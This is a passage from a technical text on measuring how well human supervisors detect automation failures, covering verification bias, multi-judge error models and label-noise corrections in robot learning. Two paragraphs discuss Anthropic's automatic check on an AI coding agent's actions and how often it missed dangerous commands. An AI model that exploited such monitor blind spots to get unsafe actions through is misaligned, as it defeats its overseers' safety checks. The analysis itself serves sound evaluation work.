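A simulator can sometimes reconstruct what the automation would have done without a takeover. In 2020 Waymo published an analysis of 6.1 million miles of automated driving around Phoenix, nearly all of it with a trained operator at the wheel. For each takeover, its engineers simulated what would have happened if the operator had not taken over. The simulations predicted 29 collisions or minor contacts in addition to the 18 that really happened, so counting only the real ones would have missed most of the total.

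For the skilled supervisor in the first table, a perfect simulator would show that 19 of the 50 takeovers prevented a drop. The log also contains one drop, so 20 of the 1,000 attempts would have failed without a takeover. These counts are enough to calculate H and F.

Real simulators make mistakes, partly because they rely on assumptions about how other drivers or objects would have reacted. If a simulator wrongly predicted a drop in 10% of needless takeovers, it would add about three false failures to the 19 real ones, which hardly matters here. But if only one of the 50 takeovers had been needed, the simulator would add about five false failures, and most of the failures in the corrected record would be false.

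### Verification bias

Analysts usually check takeovers more often than uneventful attempts, which distorts the estimated hit and false-alarm rates. Statisticians call this problem verification bias, and Begg and Greenes described it in 1983 for medical tests. Doctors are more likely to order a definitive examination for patients who test positive, so a study of only the examined patients overstates the share of ill people the test detects.

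Suppose supervisor A, who has a d′ of 2.0 and a criterion of 0.5, watches 10,000 attempts, of which 1,000 are failures. An analyst reviews recordings of all 1,290 takeovers and a random tenth of the 8,710 other attempts.

| | All attempts | Attempts the analyst reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 690 | 690 |
| Missed failures | 310 | 31 |
| Needless takeovers | 600 | 600 |
| Correct non-interventions | 8,400 | 840 |
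| H | 69% | 96% |
| F | 7% | 42% |
| d′ | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| c | 0.5 | −0.75 |

The bias barely changes d′, but it makes a reluctant supervisor look eager to intervene. Begg and Greenes's correction calculates the share of automation failures separately for reviewed takeovers and reviewed non-takeovers, then applies each share to all takeovers or non-takeovers. Here, the analyst multiplies the 31 missed failures and the 840 correct non-interventions by ten. The 95% range for H is still wide, from about 62% to 77%, because the estimate relies on only 31 missed failures. Only reviewing more non-takeovers would narrow it much.

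The correction assumes that whether an attempt is reviewed doesn't depend on whether it was failing, once the analyst has accounted for takeovers and anything else on record. Choosing attempts at random guarantees this, but the assumption may not hold if attempts are reviewed because they led to complaints.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* shows how the assumption can fail. To measure how often the automatic check missed dangerous actions, Anthropic collected 52 real ones from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. An earlier version of the check let 17% of them through. The sample could not include dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and the check may well miss a larger share of those.

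### Several people judging the same attempts

Comparing several judges can reveal their error rates even if nobody knows the true states. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a method for doctors who assess the same patients. In its two-state form, each judge j has a hit rate H_j and a false-alarm rate F_j, and the judges' errors are independent once the true state is fixed. The calculation alternates between two steps:

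1. Estimate the probability that each attempt was failing, starting with something simple such as the share of judges who would have taken over.
2. Use these probabilities to estimate p and every H_j and F_j, then use those rates to improve the probabilities, and repeat until the numbers settle.

In the second step, the odds of a failure are p/(1 − p) multiplied by H_j/F_j for each judge who would have taken over and by (1 − H_j)/(1 − F_j) for each judge who would not, which gives accurate judges more weight.

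The method needs at least three judges. Two judges produce four combinations of answers, whose frequencies give only three independent numbers for five unknowns. Three judges give seven numbers for seven unknowns. The analyst must also assume that judges are generally better than chance, because swapping the labels "failure" and "normal" would fit the answers equally well.

Anthropic's experiment is an example of judges sharing blind spots. The testers and the automatic check both blocked 137 of the dangerous commands, the testers alone blocked 6, and the check alone blocked 800. Suppose an analyst had only these counts and assumed that the two made independent errors and never blocked a safe command. The analyst would estimate the check's hit rate at 96%, because it caught 137 of the 143 commands that the testers caught. The testers caught 137 of the check's 937, so the analyst would estimate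 their hit rate at 14.6% and the total number of dangerous commands at 978.

The true figures were 89%, 13.6% and 1,053. The estimates make both judges look better than they were, because commands that one missed were also harder for the other to catch. Testers caught only 5% of the commands that the check had missed.

Welinder, Branson and colleagues addressed this in 2010 with a model close to signal detection theory. Every image, or here every attempt, has its own underlying evidence, which all judges share. Each judge sees it with a personal amount of noise and says "failure" when the result exceeds a personal threshold. A hard case is then hard for everyone. If the evidence itself has a standard deviation of s within each state, judge j's noise has a standard deviation of σ_j, and the two means are D apart, then

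d′_j = D / √(s² + σ_j²)

The model can also weight each kind of evidence differently for each judge, because one person may be good at spotting slipping grips and another at spotting wrong parts.

It is difficult to have several people judge the same robot attempt, because the first takeover ends it. The other judges have to watch a recording that stops before the takeover and report when they would have stepped in. They cannot take control and face no consequences, so their criteria may differ from those of someone at the controls.

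### Confidence ratings and changed payoffs

If the true states are unknown, confidence ratings from one person are not enough to estimate accuracy. A six-point scale yields five independent frequencies, but the equal-variance model has seven unknowns: p, d′ and five criteria. Two people who rate the same attempts on this scale yield 35 frequencies for 13 unknowns, so ratings can make up for the lack of a third judge. The calculation still assumes that their errors are independent and the evidence is Gaussian.

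An owner can also vary the payoffs, for example by changing the bonus for preventing a drop. Each new payoff adds a takeover rate to the record but also an unknown criterion, so the extra data help only if the analyst knows how far the criterion should move. For a supervisor who follows the cost rule, a tenfold change in the cost ratio moves c by 2.3/d′, so three payoffs would be enough to estimate p, d′ and the starting criterion. But people usually move their criterion too little, and an analyst who assumed a full shift could mistake the small movement for high sensitivity and overestimate d′.

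### Correcting the labels

Once the analyst has estimates of H and F, rearranging the label-noise equation gives the probability of failure in situation s:

η(s) = (P(takeover | s) − F) / (H − F)

Suppose supervisor A takes over in 10% of attempts with metal parts and 20% of attempts with glass ones, with the same hit rate (H) and false-alarm rate (F) for both. The corrected failure rates are 5.3% and 21.4%, a fourfold difference, although the takeover rates differ only twofold. The lower estimate depends heavily on F. If the analyst took F to be 5% when it was 6.7%, the estimates would be 7.8% and 23.4%.

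Dividing by H − F also magnifies chance variation. After n attempts, the standard error of the corrected estimate is

√(P(1 − P)/n) / (H − F)

where P is the takeover rate in that situation. The next table assumes that 10% of attempts truly fail and that the analyst has 1,000 of them.

| H | F | Takeover rate | Standard error of the failure rate | Attempts needed, compared with correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
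| 0.95 | 0.05 | 14% | 1.2 points | 1.7 times |
| 0.69 | 0.067 | 13% | 1.7 points | 3.2 times |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 12% | 5.1 points | 29 times |
| 0.15 | 0.10 | 10.5% | 19 points | 420 times |
| 0.11 | 0.10 | 10.1% | 95 points | 10,000 times |

The takeover rate looks ordinary in every row, but the estimate is useless in the last two. These figures were calculated as if H and F were known exactly, so the real uncertainty is larger.

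Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues built the same correction into training in 2013. A learner normally adjusts itself to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly its prediction fits the label. Let L₁ be the loss if the true label is "failure" and L₀ the loss if it is "normal". The corrected losses are

after a takeover: [(1 − F)·L₁ − (1 − H)·L₀] / (H − F)

after no takeover: [H·L₀ − F·L₁] / (H − F)

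For a real failure, the supervisor takes over with probability H and doesn't with probability 1 − H. Weighting the two formulas by these probabilities and adding them gives L₁. The same calculation with F gives L₀ for a normal attempt, so the corrected loss is right on average even though some individual labels are wrong.

With supervisor A's rates, a takeover counts as 1.5 failures minus half a normal attempt. With a hit rate of 0.15 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10, it counts as 18 failures minus 17 normal attempts, so a few chance takeovers can dominate training. Because of the negative terms, a large neural network that memorises individual attempts can also sometimes push the corrected loss down without limit, which rewards extreme confidence in noisy labels.

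Both corrections assume the same H and F in every situation. If the supervisor misses more failures when a part is hidden, the analyst needs separate estimates for hidden and visible parts.

### Learning the supervisor's rule

Some training methods model the supervisor's decision directly. *MILE* uses a probit model, which turns a difference in value into a probability through the Gaussian curve. Let Q(s, a) be the long-term value of action a in situation s, with a the action that the person would take, and let Q̄(s) be the average value of the actions that the person expects from the robot. The probability of a takeover is then

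Φ((Q(s, a) − Q̄(s) − k) / σ)

Here k is the effort of intervening, and σ is the randomness in the decision. *MILE* writes the effort as c, but this c is not the criterion measured from the midpoint. The gap between the two values is the evidence, and k is the threshold it must exceed.

These values aren't available to the robot, so *MILE* assumes a fixed mathematical relation in which people choose better actions more often. It can then replace differences in value with differences in the logarithm of the probability that the person chooses each action. It trains two neural networks together on the record, including steps without a takeover. One predicts the person's actions and becomes the robot's new control program, and the other predicts what the person expects the robot to do.

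*MILE* learns the evidence, but the researchers set the detection parameters, k and σ, by hand for each task. For the real robot they chose k = 70 and σ = 100, which means that a person who saw no advantage in their own action would still take over on 24% of steps. If that rate were wrong for a particular supervisor, training could fit the difference only by changing the model's estimates of the person's actions or expectations.

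In simulation, *MILE* matched or outperformed five other methods on four tasks after 15 supervised attempts, but it had an advantage because the simulated supervisor followed *MILE*'s own model. A real robot learned to put an octagonal block through a matching hole with 80% success after four rounds of three attempts each. In a separate study, ten people took over about 30–40% of the time, and *MILE* predicted their takeovers better than an ordinary neural network or always predicting no takeover. These comparisons show that *MILE* can predict people's decisions, but they don't show how often those decisions were right.

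*Q-OIL* found that takeovers tend to follow stalled progress. It also ranked six learning methods by their final success with real people and compared that ranking with the rankings from simulated supervisors. The ranking from a simulated supervisor that responds to stalled progress matched perfectly, while those from supervisors that judged single actions or took over at random matched less well. A model that reproduces the ranking is useful for choosing a learning method, but the match doesn't show that the model's takeover probabilities equal a real supervisor's H and F.

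Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, try to spare the supervisor from watching constantly. In their method, AIM, an expert watches the first one or two attempts, and afterwards the robot decides when to ask for help. The robot learns a score for each action in each situation. The training target is −1 for the expert's action and +1 for a robot action that differs from it by more than a set amount. A further training step passes scores back to earlier moments, so the robot can ask for help before it makes a mistake.

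The robot asks for help when the score exceeds a threshold, which AIM sets so that 5% of the situations in the robot's own record lie above it. This quota does not depend on how harmful a missed failure would be. If 20% of situations needed help, the robot would ask for it in at most a quarter of them. If only 0.1% did, nearly all its requests would be needless. AIM therefore learns which situations look worst, but it does not estimate the expert's d′ or learn the expert's criterion from the consequences of errors. During the first attempts, it treats the expert as a perfect detector of actions that differ too much from the expert's own.

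Cai and colleagues tested AIM in a driving simulator, allowing each method 2,000 steps of the expert's attention. Cars trained with AIM completed 82% of test drives, close to the expert's 84%, while the other methods reached at most 62%. In a navigation task, AIM reached 63% and the best alternative 42%. The expert was a trained neural network that intervened whenever the car's action differed enough from its own, which is the same rule AIM is designed to learn. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed a correct expert and tested no people, so the results don't show what AIM would learn from a supervisor who misses failures or interrupts normal driving.
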